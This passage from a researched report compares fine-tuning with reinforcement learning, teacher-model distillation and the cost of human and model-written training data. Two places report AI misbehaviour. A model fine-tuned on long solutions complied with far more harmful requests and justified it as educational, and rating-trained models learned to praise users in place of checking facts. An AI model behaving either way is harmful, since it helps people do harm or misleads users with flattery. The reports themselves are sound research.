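The recovery also depended on the solutions used for training. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems with human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection, which are short and sometimes skip steps. Programming accuracy fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, IFEval from 64.2% to 52.8%, and even MATH500 from 77.8% to 74.8%. Training on short solutions taken from the end of Qwen3-32B's answers instead raised all three scores, to 40.3%, 71.7% and 82.4%.

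Ren and colleagues attribute this contrast to the quality of the solutions. But the solutions they compare also come from different authors, and a related model's wording is probably closer to the student's own than a mathematician's is. Experiments on forgetting suggest that training on text closer to the student's wording would do less damage even if both sets of solutions were equally good.

The subject of the training data mattered less than one might expect. Training Qwen3-14B on long solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target, raised its MATH500 score to 91.5% and its science score to 53.0%. The puzzle requires almost no mathematical knowledge, but its solutions contain many attempts, checks and changes of plan. The same data raised the MATH500 score of the weaker InternLM2.5-20B only from 53.7% to 54.5%.

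Small models gained the least. Qwen3-1.7B trained on the full mathematical set went from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on the science questions, with answers that still averaged 28,200 tokens. Its score did rise from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But a researcher who tested only small models could easily conclude that fine-tuning does not transfer.

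The model trained on long solutions also complied with more harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter models 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. The base model complied fully with 20.0% of the requests, the model trained on short solutions with 23.3%, and the model trained on long ones with 53.7%. After training on long solutions, the model's reasoning often included justifications for complying, such as that the request was for educational purposes. The short and long datasets had the same problems and final solutions, so the longer reasoning is the likely cause. Ren and colleagues tested only base and fine-tuned models for safety, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning would have done less harm.

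### Equal prompts with unequal help

For comparison, Ren and colleagues trained the same base model with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, using the same problems, batch size and number of weight updates as in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored 95.1% on MATH500 and 63.3% on the science questions, while the better of two GRPO models scored 86.6% and 51.2%. Results on instruction following and truthfulness were mixed.

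This result reverses the usual ranking, but the fine-tuned model was trained on complete solutions from a larger model, while the GRPO model had only its own attempts and their scores. Ren and colleagues also did not match the total computation of the two methods, and they warn that GRPO is sensitive to how developers design the reward. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, though it is still informative for a developer with a good teacher model.

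Equal numbers of prompts can also favour reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer the weight

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation come from the group. Suppose two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer then gets a weight of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, all the weights are zero and the problem has no effect on training. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per prompt uses an eighth as many samples and includes no information about which answers are wrong.

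Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much of the gap comes from this difference. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematical problems, sampling eight answers to each. The model's average score rose from 42.7 to 50.9 across five mathematics benchmarks, and from 33.8 to 43.8 across 12 tests in other areas, including science, planning and Chinese-language exams.

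They then fine-tuned separate copies of the base model on correct answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger model, on correct answers from the copy they had just trained by reinforcement learning, and on a mix of the two. The table gives the average across the 12 general tests.

| Training | Examples or samples | General average |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | none | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
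| SFT, larger model's text | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's text | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% larger model | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, larger model's text | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's text | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL-trained model, 10% larger model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

Every copy fine-tuned on one correct answer per prompt scored about as well in mathematics as models trained with reinforcement learning, but worse on the general tests. This matches what Huan and colleagues had found.

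Most of that gap comes from two related tests, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it. On MMLU-Pro, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%, the copy trained on its text 19.4%, and the copy trained on the larger model's text 1.1%. The questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would score around 10%. A score of 1.1% suggests that the copy usually failed to give an answer the scoring software could read. Without these two tests, the averages are 44.7 for reinforcement learning, 43.2 for fine-tuning on the RL-trained model's text and 44.5 for the 70/30 mixture. The fine-tuned models' apparent weakness in reasoning may therefore be partly a problem with answer format.

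### Equal samples

Hou and colleagues next matched the fine-tuning data more closely to the data used in reinforcement learning. During the GRPO run, the model had found at least one correct answer to only about 10,000 of the problems. Fine-tuning on one correct answer to each of these gave better general scores than fine-tuning on the larger set, which had one answer to almost every problem. Hou and colleagues suggest that training on problems that are too hard for the model can harm generalisation.

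They then fine-tuned a copy on as many correct answers to each problem as the GRPO run had produced, 39,623 in total, and its general performance came close to that of reinforcement learning. Next, they added 98,641 wrong answers to match the full number of samples. All the text in this larger set came from the RL-trained model. The copy trained on it averaged 43.7, compared with 43.8 for reinforcement learning.

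More than 70% of the examples in the final set thus end in a wrong answer, and fine-tuning makes each of them more probable. This seems at odds with the theory that a model copies its demonstrators' mistakes, but Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong attempts still contain many correct steps. GRPO, unlike fine-tuning, lowers the probability of wrong answers, so a model may learn different things from the two methods even when they use the same number of samples.

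To control for the extra computation that a larger dataset requires, Hou and colleagues trained for three epochs on the 39,623 correct answers, which takes about as much computation as one pass through the full set. They also trained repeatedly on smaller random portions of the full set. All of these runs did worse on the general tests than a single pass through the full set.

Ren and colleagues found the opposite in one comparison. With 640 updates each, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, and one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. The two studies' results may differ because of the training text. Long solutions from another model are hard to learn, and a single pass may have left the model in the early dip. Text from a model that began as a copy of the student should be easier to fit, so new examples may help more than repetition. Neither study tested this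 explanation.

Hou and colleagues think additional samples help because they contain rarer ways of solving a problem. They used a language model to label the methods in each answer, which found 138, such as symmetry arguments and proof by contradiction. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. Answers sampled during the GRPO run covered 137 methods. A set with eight answers per prompt from the finished model covered 132, and a set with one answer per prompt covered 101.

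One experiment tested whether rare methods matter by fine-tuning a copy of the model on answers that used only common ones. On MMLU-Pro, this copy used rare methods 455 times and reached the right answer in 40 of those cases. The copy trained on the full range used them 550 times and was right in 108. The training data clearly affected which methods the model used. The number of correct answers is weaker evidence, because it also depends on each copy's overall accuracy on the test.

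They also prove a version of this argument for a one-layer network. Each question has K correct answers, each with its own cue in the prompt, and the fine-tuning data contain one answer often and the others rarely. At test time, the prompt contains the cue for only one answer. If that answer made up at least 1/log K of the training answers to its question, the fine-tuned network's error is of order 1/K³. If it made up at most 1/K, the network's accuracy is at most one half. For K = 100, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%.

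In the same theorem, reinforcement learning generalises to every answer, however rare. But the proof assumes that training uses the exact average reward over all answers and starts from a network that attends equally to every cue. A real model learns only from the answers it samples, so a method it almost never tries may never earn a reward. The theorem is therefore better at explaining how missing methods could hurt fine-tuning than at predicting what reinforcement learning would do in practice.

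### The source of the text

Fine-tuning on the 90/10 mixture gave the best result in the study, an average of 44.4 compared with 43.8 for reinforcement learning. The standard errors are 0.42 and 0.43, so the lead is only about one standard error of the difference. These errors account only for the choice of test questions, because Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with other random seeds. They also used the same tests to pick the best of several mixtures.

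On another base model, Qwen3-8B, the 90/10 mixture scored 41.3, below the 42.5 for reinforcement learning. An equal mixture scored highest, at 42.6. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning on these tests, but not that it does better.

Extra data helped more when it came from the RL-trained model than from the larger model. Going from one answer per prompt to 138,264 examples raised the average by 5.0 points with the RL-trained model's text and by 1.8 points with the larger model's. The copy trained on the larger model's text ended at 36.7, 7 points below the other copy. Both sets had the same numbers of right and wrong answers, and both copies were trained with the same objective.

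This recipe cannot replace reinforcement learning, because it needs an RL-trained model to generate most of the training data. A developer would have to run reinforcement learning first, sample more than 100,000 answers from the resulting model, and then fine-tune another copy to reach about the same score. The experiment does show that the standard fine-tuning loss can transfer general reasoning gains when the training text contains them. It does not show whether a developer could obtain equally suitable text without reinforcement learning.

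Ren and colleagues' results suggest that training only on a larger model's solutions can sometimes improve performance outside mathematics, as it did for Qwen3-14B. They trained a stronger base model for eight epochs with a learning rate five times as high, whereas Hou and colleagues trained for one epoch. Hou and colleagues' weak results with the larger model's text may therefore partly reflect the early dip in performance. Ren and colleagues also kept only correct solutions, while most of the text in Hou and colleagues' large sets led to a wrong answer. Longer training on correct solutions from the larger model would help separate these explanations.

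### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Most developers use both methods, fine-tuning first and applying reinforcement learning afterwards. Hou and colleagues cite work by Jin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can restore abilities on unfamiliar tasks that fine-tuning had damaged. A temporary loss after fine-tuning therefore matters less if reinforcement learning follows.

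Researchers have also tried to merge the two stages. Yu and colleagues describe methods that add the two losses and adjust their weights during training. Other methods use demonstrations for problems the model fails and reinforcement learning for those it can solve. The usual baseline for such methods is plain fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues (2026) found that software bugs caused some of the reported gains over this baseline, so those gains are not evidence for the newer methods.

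Feiyang Kang and colleagues found that high scores after fine-tuning can be a poor guide to the gains from later reinforcement learning, so the best fine-tuned model may be the wrong one to continue training. A developer who plans to use both stages should therefore compare candidate datasets after a short trial of reinforcement learning as well as after fine-tuning.

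## Industry records: where demonstrations come from and what they cost

Researchers often get demonstrations, the example answers in a fine-tuning dataset, cheaply from websites, existing benchmarks or other models. Companies that sell language models also pay professionals to write them, but few of these companies publish what they spend. The available figures come from company announcements, leaked documents, journalists' interviews and a few academic estimates, and some are much more reliable than others.

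### Why an answer costs more than a judgement

To demonstrate a task, an expert has to do all of it. A lawyer who writes a sample contract has to research, draft and revise every clause. A second lawyer should then check the contract, because fine-tuning will teach the model any mistakes left in it. A lawyer who judges two finished contracts only has to read them and pick the better one. People can also judge some work they could not have produced, and so could not have demonstrated, such as a program that passes its tests.

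Invented figures can illustrate the costs. Suppose a developer wants 13,000 answers, about the number of prompts in InstructGPT's fine-tuning set, and each takes half an hour to write at $40 an hour. The answers would cost $260,000. If comparing two ready-made answers takes five minutes, 13,000 comparisons would cost about $43,000 at the same rate. Specialist work would cost more: 10,000 tasks that take eight hours each at $95 an hour would cost $7.6 million, and having a second specialist spend two hours checking each one would add $1.9 million.

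The hours in these sums are guesses, but there are published figures for pay. Dzieza and Field (2025), in *Feeding the machine*, a feature for The Verge, report that Surge AI, one of the largest sellers of training data, paid workers around $30 an hour. At that rate, the 13,000 answers would cost $195,000. Mercor, which recruits professionals for the same kind of work, claims to pay an average of $95 an hour, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. At $95 an hour, the same answers would cost $617,500. In TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor's chief executive gave a top rate of $200 an hour. At that rate, the 10,000 specialist tasks would cost $16 million.

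These rates do not separate doctors from lawyers or programmers. Mercor's average is also for work testing and scoring models, so people who write full answers may earn more or less. The developer pays more than the worker receives. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article based on leaked Mercor documents, reports that contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue. If that share applied to the specialist tasks, the developer would pay $11.4 million for $7.6 million in wages.

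### The market for expert work

In early 2024, the data company Scale AI asked Mercor, then a small recruiting firm, for 1,200 software engineers. Dzieza and Field describe this request as the start of Mercor's move into training data. AI developers were trying to teach their models to program, and the workers who had labelled images for self-driving cars could not supply the programming examples.

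Several companies have since reported very fast growth, though few of their figures are audited or public. Reuters' *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (Vinn and Hu, 2025) gives a figure for Surge, and *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives a later one. Mercor's figures come from the documents behind The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* and from a public claim by its chief executive, which *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) repeats. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion* covers Snorkel, which sells finished datasets. The table gives the main figures and their sources.

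| Company | Revenue | Period | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | over $1 billion | 2024 | Press report (Vinn and Hu) |
| Surge | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Press report, origin unclear (Moreau) |
| Mercor | $614 million, gross | first half of 2026 | Leaked documents (The Information) |
| Mercor | over $2 billion, annualized | June 2026 | Company claim (Riley) |
| Handshake | over $150 million, annualized | November 2025 | Press report (Dzieza and Field) |
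| Handshake | nearly $1 billion, gross annualized | 2026 | Two unnamed people (The Information) |
| Snorkel AI | over $350 million, annualized | September 2026 | Company claim (Reuters) |

An annualized figure is usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a growing company it is well above what the company has earned in a year. Mercor's $2 billion corresponds to about $167 million in June, while its revenue averaged $102 million a month in the first half of 2026. The two figures are compatible if revenue rose quickly during those months. "Gross" means the figure includes the money Mercor passes on to contractors.

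Other claims are harder to reconcile. Mercor's chief executive told TechCrunch that the company paid contractors over $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. That exceeds the $500 million in annualized revenue Mercor announced in September 2025, so the two figures probably describe different months. Revenue at Handshake, which began as a job site for students, rose from $150 million in November to $550 million in January, according to the two press reports, though some of the increase may come from different ways of counting.

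In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's chief executive describes more than five million experts in the company's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If contractors received two-thirds of the revenue in the first half of 2026, they earned about $410 million, an average of $82 for each of five million people, so most people in the network must have done little or no paid work in that period.

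Nobody has published a reliable total for what AI developers spend. Investors and industry insiders gave Dzieza and Field rough estimates of more than $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. Known sales add up to less than $4 billion: $1.4 billion for Surge, the $2 billion that Scale reportedly expected for the year, and the roughly $360 million that the leaked documents imply for Mercor. The rest may have gone to smaller sellers, or the estimates may be too high.

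The sellers depend on these few customers. According to The Information, makers of large general-purpose models provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by late July, according to the Chinese article. Appen, an older Australian data company, shows the risk of such dependence. It once got 80% of its revenue from five technology companies, and its market value fell from the equivalent of $4.3 billion in 2020 to less than $130 million in 2025.

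### From written answers to rubrics and practice environments

Much of this money now pays for work other than writing demonstrations. Developers first added large numbers of human ratings, but a rating is a crude signal. Dzieza and Field describe models that learned to praise users for making an excellent point, which raters like, instead of checking facts. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks then produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Legal briefs and consulting reports have no such check, so developers pay professionals to write down what a good brief or report must contain.

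The result is a grading rubric, a list of criteria that a model or a person can apply to any answer to the same request. Dzieza and Field give an example from a medical benchmark that OpenAI released. A user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and an answer earns credit for telling the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The whole benchmark has nearly 50,000 criteria.

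A rubric may cost as much to write as a demonstration. People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field that one often takes ten hours or more. Others in the industry said developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. As a rough illustration, at ten hours each and $95 an hour, 10,000 rubrics would cost $9.5 million and 100,000 would cost $95 million.

Developers can reuse a rubric. Eight hours of work on a demonstration produces one completion, while a rubric that takes ten hours to write can score thousands of sampled answers, including ones better than its author could write. But if the rubric leaves out something that makes an answer good, reinforcement learning will favour answers that meet the listed criteria and neglect the rest.

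Many office tasks also require a model to use software, so developers need environments where it can practise. These are simplified copies of programs and websites, in which the model clicks and types until it completes a task. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes much of the outsourcing of these environments to the routine programming needed to copy existing websites, which is slow work for a developer's own staff. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

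Some buyers want work that already exists. TechCrunch found a Mercor advertisement seeking a start-up's chief technology officer or co-founder who could authorise access to a large codebase in commercial use. Such code records how professionals solved real problems over years, and no contractor could reproduce it in a few hours. The code may also belong to an employer rather than the person offering it.

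Surge's founder told Dzieza and Field that demand for the older kinds of work keeps increasing and that the newer kinds complement them. Software engineering was the largest field, followed by finance and consulting. Law was popular too, although its results are harder to verify.

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, sees this spending as evidence that training in a few fields does not carry over to all others. If it did, developers would need less human data as their models improved, but they are buying more of it for increasingly specific tasks. Foody likewise argues that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius", though he sells the data that would make up for it. The spending alone does not prove this, because developers may buy specialised data as the quickest way to a product, even if a model would eventually manage without it. Hou and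 colleagues and Ren and colleagues also measured transfer from mathematics to other subjects, which suggests that the limit is not very narrow.

### What the pretraining text would have cost

Developers pay for demonstrations but have collected most of their pretraining text for nothing. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write that text from scratch. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute, or 1,800 an hour, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The cost of a dataset with W words is then

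cost = (W / 1,800) × $3.85

A trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion. Kandpal and Raffel applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared the results with estimated training costs, which covered hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. For GPT-4, it would have cost 300 times as much. Kandpal and Raffel summarise the range as 10 to 1,000 times, although their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000.

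Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train large models. The cost exceeded 10% of revenue for eight of them and total revenue for three. They conclude that even at these low rates, only the richest companies could afford to pay authors. They propose research on royalties, on training methods that need less data and on ways to trace who wrote a web page.

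The wage and writing speed are chosen to keep the estimate low. At 30 words a minute, a writer has no time to think or look anything up. By this method, the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560, whereas its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

The method also prices every word as if somebody had to write it again, including spam, near-duplicates and text that adds little to the model, which pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. A developer who had to pay for each word would buy far fewer and choose more carefully. Most authors also wrote for some other purpose, and a licence to use existing text can cost much less than a replacement. The estimate therefore gives a rough sense of how much labour went into the data, but it does not predict what developers would pay in a market.

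Kandpal and Raffel discuss objections to paying people whose writing is used to train models. Some people argue that a model learns from text the way a programmer learns from a blog post, and a programmer who earns a promotion with that knowledge owes the blogger nothing. Courts in the United States were still considering whether such training counts as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Compulsory payment could also shut out small companies and strengthen the largest ones.

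Demonstrations are expensive for their length because the buyer pays mostly for the time an expert spends working out what to write. If the 13,000 answers from the earlier example had 200 words each, the same formula would give a cost of about $5,600. At half an hour each and Surge's $30 an hour, they cost $195,000, or 35 times as much. Surge's rate is nearly eight times the wage in the formula, and at 200 words per half hour, the experts write at less than a quarter of the typing speed it assumes.

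### What an answer from a model costs

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for the same task done by people and by models. The task was to mark which aspects, such as food or service, each sentence in a set of German restaurant reviews praised or criticised. The researchers recruited crowd workers online at £9 an hour and had three of them label each sentence.

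| Source of the label | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|
| Three crowd workers | £0.41 |
| Commercial model (GPT-5.2 Pro) | about $0.36 |
| Model on the researchers' own hardware | at most $0.0025 |
| Expert | no price given |

The model prices are estimates based on about 10,000 tokens per sentence, because the prompt includes many worked examples. Running a smaller model on one's own hardware cost less than a hundredth as much as using the commercial model. The students worked for course credits, and the expert was a doctoral student who spent several hours correcting existing labels. Donhauser and colleagues expect large-scale expert labelling from scratch to be costly and hard to organise. Models trained on the expert's labels usually performed best.

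These labels are short, and a written demonstration needs more output. The commercial model in the study cost $168 per million output tokens, so 13,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $1,100. A worked solution of 20,000 tokens would cost $3.36, compared with $760 for an expert who needs eight hours at $95 an hour.

A fair comparison has to include the model's failures. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of a correct answer as

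v = C / R

where C is the cost of one attempt and R the probability that it is correct. A model that charges $1 an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $4 per correct answer. If it never succeeds, the cost is infinite, and the developer has to hire an expert.

Erol and colleagues then calculated the average cost of a correct answer if a buyer used either a given model or an expert for each problem, whichever was cheaper. They estimated the expert's cost from typical pay and working times. For problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the average was $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B available and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. For graduate-level science questions, the average fell less, from $18.58 to $8.18. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest available cost for hard mathematical problems halved every few months. These models are now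 old, so the method is more useful than the dollar figures.

The calculation assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer at no cost. This is true of a benchmark with known answers, but a developer who wants demonstrations of new tasks may have to pay for checking. If K is the cost of checking one attempt, the formula becomes

v = (C + K) / R

Suppose a quarter of the model's $3.36 solutions are correct. If an automatic check is free, each correct solution costs $13.44. If an expert paid $95 an hour spends half an hour checking each attempt, each correct solution costs about $203, still much less than the $760 for one written by hand. But if only one attempt in 20 is correct, the cost with expert checking rises to about $1,017, and having the expert write the solution is cheaper. The saving from model-written demonstrations therefore depends more on the success rate and the cost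 of checking than on the price of tokens.

### How developers' reports describe the change

Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 is an early record of a developer moving away from written demonstrations. Millions of public fine-tuning examples were available, but Meta got better results from a smaller set written by its own contractors, and stopped collecting after 27,540. When the researchers compared 180 of the human answers with samples from the tuned model, the samples were often just as good. Meta then put more of its effort into collecting human comparisons of model responses, and gathered over a million.

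The report also gives a reason unrelated to price. Contractors differ greatly in how well they write, and a model fine-tuned on all their answers learns the weak ones along with the strong ones, as the theory of maximum likelihood predicts. People agree more readily on which of two answers is better. However, the check covered only 180 examples, all of them general requests to an assistant, so it is weak evidence about specialist work, where the gap between the model and a good professional was much wider in 2023.

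Later reports describe data in which people wrote very little. In 2024, Nvidia reported that models had produced more than 98% of the data it used to tune Nemotron-4 340B, with only about 20,000 examples from human annotators. DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V3 model describes using an earlier DeepSeek model to write the answers for creative writing and simple questions, and people to check them.

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning solutions that DeepSeek sampled from a partly trained version of the model and filtered for quality. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and factual questions, and some of them came from V3's data. DeepSeek used the set to train R1 and then to fine-tune smaller Qwen and Llama models as students. Meta's Muse Glimmer, taught by Muse Spark, is a 2026 example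 of such a student.

Human-written examples can take up most of the spending on a dataset even when they are a small share of it. In a hypothetical set of one million examples, people write 2% and a model writes the rest. At half an hour each and $95 an hour, the 20,000 human examples would cost $950,000. The 980,000 model-written examples, at 500 tokens each and $168 per million tokens, would cost about $82,000. More than nine-tenths of the spending on answers would then go to the human examples. This may be why sales of expert work have grown while developers report mostly model-written data.

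Sellers also combine human work with automated methods. Snorkel's chief executive told Reuters that experts design the scenarios, tasks and rubrics, while models do much of the checking. He expects all useful training data to include some human input for the foreseeable future, and to need automated methods too. His company sells this combination, so he has a commercial interest in both predictions.

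### Disputes over copying another company's model

A developer without a strong model of its own may want to use a competitor's as the teacher. Large model providers generally forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its model Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a memo to members of Congress that month. China rejected the accusations.

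The numbers are Anthropic's own. A company can count exchanges from accounts it has identified as fraudulent, but it has to infer who controlled those accounts and cannot see how the answers were used. Some may have gone into a fine-tuning set, while others may have been used to grade another model's work or to compare products.

Critics replied that the accusers had also trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books. Using false accounts and breaking terms of service raise different legal questions from copying public text. But the argument that a model may learn from text as a person does seems to apply equally to a student model that learns from Claude's answers. A developer that relies on that argument for its own training needs another ground for complaint, such as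 fraud or a security risk.

It is also uncertain how much the copied answers contributed. At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would amount to 16 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of the 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's pretraining. But 16 million examples would be a large fine-tuning set, about 20 times the size of the R1 set. Paying people to write that many answers would cost $240 million, at half an hour per answer and $30 an hour. However, Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the size of the R1 set.

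A student model's learning depends on more than the number of examples, because Ren and colleagues gained more from a larger model's solutions than Hou and colleagues did with far more examples. Measuring the effect of Claude's answers would require training the same model with and without them, and only the accused companies could do that with their own data.

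## Teacher experiments: how well a stronger model replaces the human expert

Researchers can measure what a student model gains from a teacher model by testing the student before and after it trains on the teacher's answers. In experiments from 2023, students learned a chatbot's style but hardly any of its knowledge. Since 2025, students trained on long worked solutions have improved greatly in mathematics and programming. In a newer method, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them, but the scores become unreliable when the student's text differs greatly from the teacher's.

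### From seed tasks to a training set

A developer who uses a teacher needs prompts as well as answers. The usual procedure starts with a small set of human-written seed tasks. A model uses a few of them as examples to generate similar tasks, the teacher answers these, and software removes faulty or repeated examples. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the rest.

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) began with 175 seed tasks, each with one worked example. At every step, GPT-3 received eight tasks, six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and wrote new ones. For each new task, it then wrote an input, if one was needed, followed by an answer. Writing the input first worked badly for classification. When the task was to find grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 wrote mostly correct sentences. For classification tasks, the researchers therefore had the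 model choose the label first and then write an input to match.

The software dropped any instruction whose wording overlapped too much with an existing one, as measured by ROUGE-L. It also dropped instructions that mentioned pictures, as well as examples that gave different answers to the same input. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable.

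Even with these errors, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the examples raised its ROUGE-L score against reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100 on 119 unfamiliar tasks. An early InstructGPT model, trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 was both teacher and student, so almost no knowledge came from outside the model. The low starting score also exaggerates the gain, because the untuned model often repeated itself and did not stop, which reduces overlap with a reference answer regardless of what the model knows.

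In human ratings, the benefit of more examples almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions. Improving the answers helped more than adding examples. When Wang and colleagues had a later InstructGPT model rewrite all the answers, a student trained on them did 10% better than one trained on GPT-3's original answers.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used that later model, text-davinci-003, as the teacher from the start. The same 175 seed tasks produced 52,000 examples for less than $500, or about one cent each. Paying people $30 an hour to write the answers would have cost $130,000, even at only five minutes each. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

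Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. The test requests were for things like emails and social media posts, where a fluent answer is usually a good one. Outside the comparison, Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. The researchers noted that Alpaca invented facts more often than its teacher.

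### Style without the knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how close such students came to their teachers. They collected ChatGPT answers that people had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, and trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this text. Crowd workers compared the students' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's and judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good or better.

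The same training brought almost no benefit on benchmarks. Scores for broad knowledge (MMLU), short programs (HumanEval) and factual questions (Natural Questions) stayed flat or fell. Adding more ChatGPT text did not help, but using a larger base model did. The table shows accuracy in per cent on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
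| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The score may have fallen from 17% to 10% because of how the benchmark grades answers, not because the model lost knowledge. The benchmark accepts only an exact match with a short reference answer, so a chatty sentence that contains the right name can count as wrong. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such drops to a conflict between the conversational training text and the tests. But the multiple-choice and programming scores didn't rise either.

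For the narrower dataset, ChatGPT wrote about 6,000 short questions and answers, using ten real ones as examples. Training on these closed 36% of the 7B model's gap to ChatGPT and 64% of the 13B model's. Some of this gain may come from learning the short format. Targeted data from a teacher can evidently help with a particular kind of question, even when a much larger collection of general conversations does not.

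The students copied ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student trained on 150 million tokens and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. In one example, ChatGPT and a student both explained the difference between two reinforcement learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but every point in the student's list was wrong.

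Crowd workers without training in the subject could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern. The students also learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did, and their output became less toxic. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation can replace expensive demonstrations if the base model is already strong, but cannot make up for a weak one.

### Worked solutions from reasoning models

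The student models in DeepSeek's R1 report gave different results from earlier ones. DeepSeek trained them mostly on long solutions from an early version of R1, which included attempts, checks and corrections, and did not use reinforcement learning on the students themselves. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on AIME 2024 (an American school mathematics competition), MATH500 and graduate-level science questions.

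| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o in mathematics but was far behind it in science, which depends more on knowledge. When DeepSeek trained the 32B base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, the model reached only 47.0% on AIME. For a model of that size, training on a stronger model's solutions worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

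Two other projects in early 2025 showed that a much smaller set could be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues selected 1,000 problems from 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and took the solutions from a Google reasoning model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when software appended "Wait" each time the model was about to stop, to make it continue. Training on all 59,000 problems gave 53.3% and took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7.

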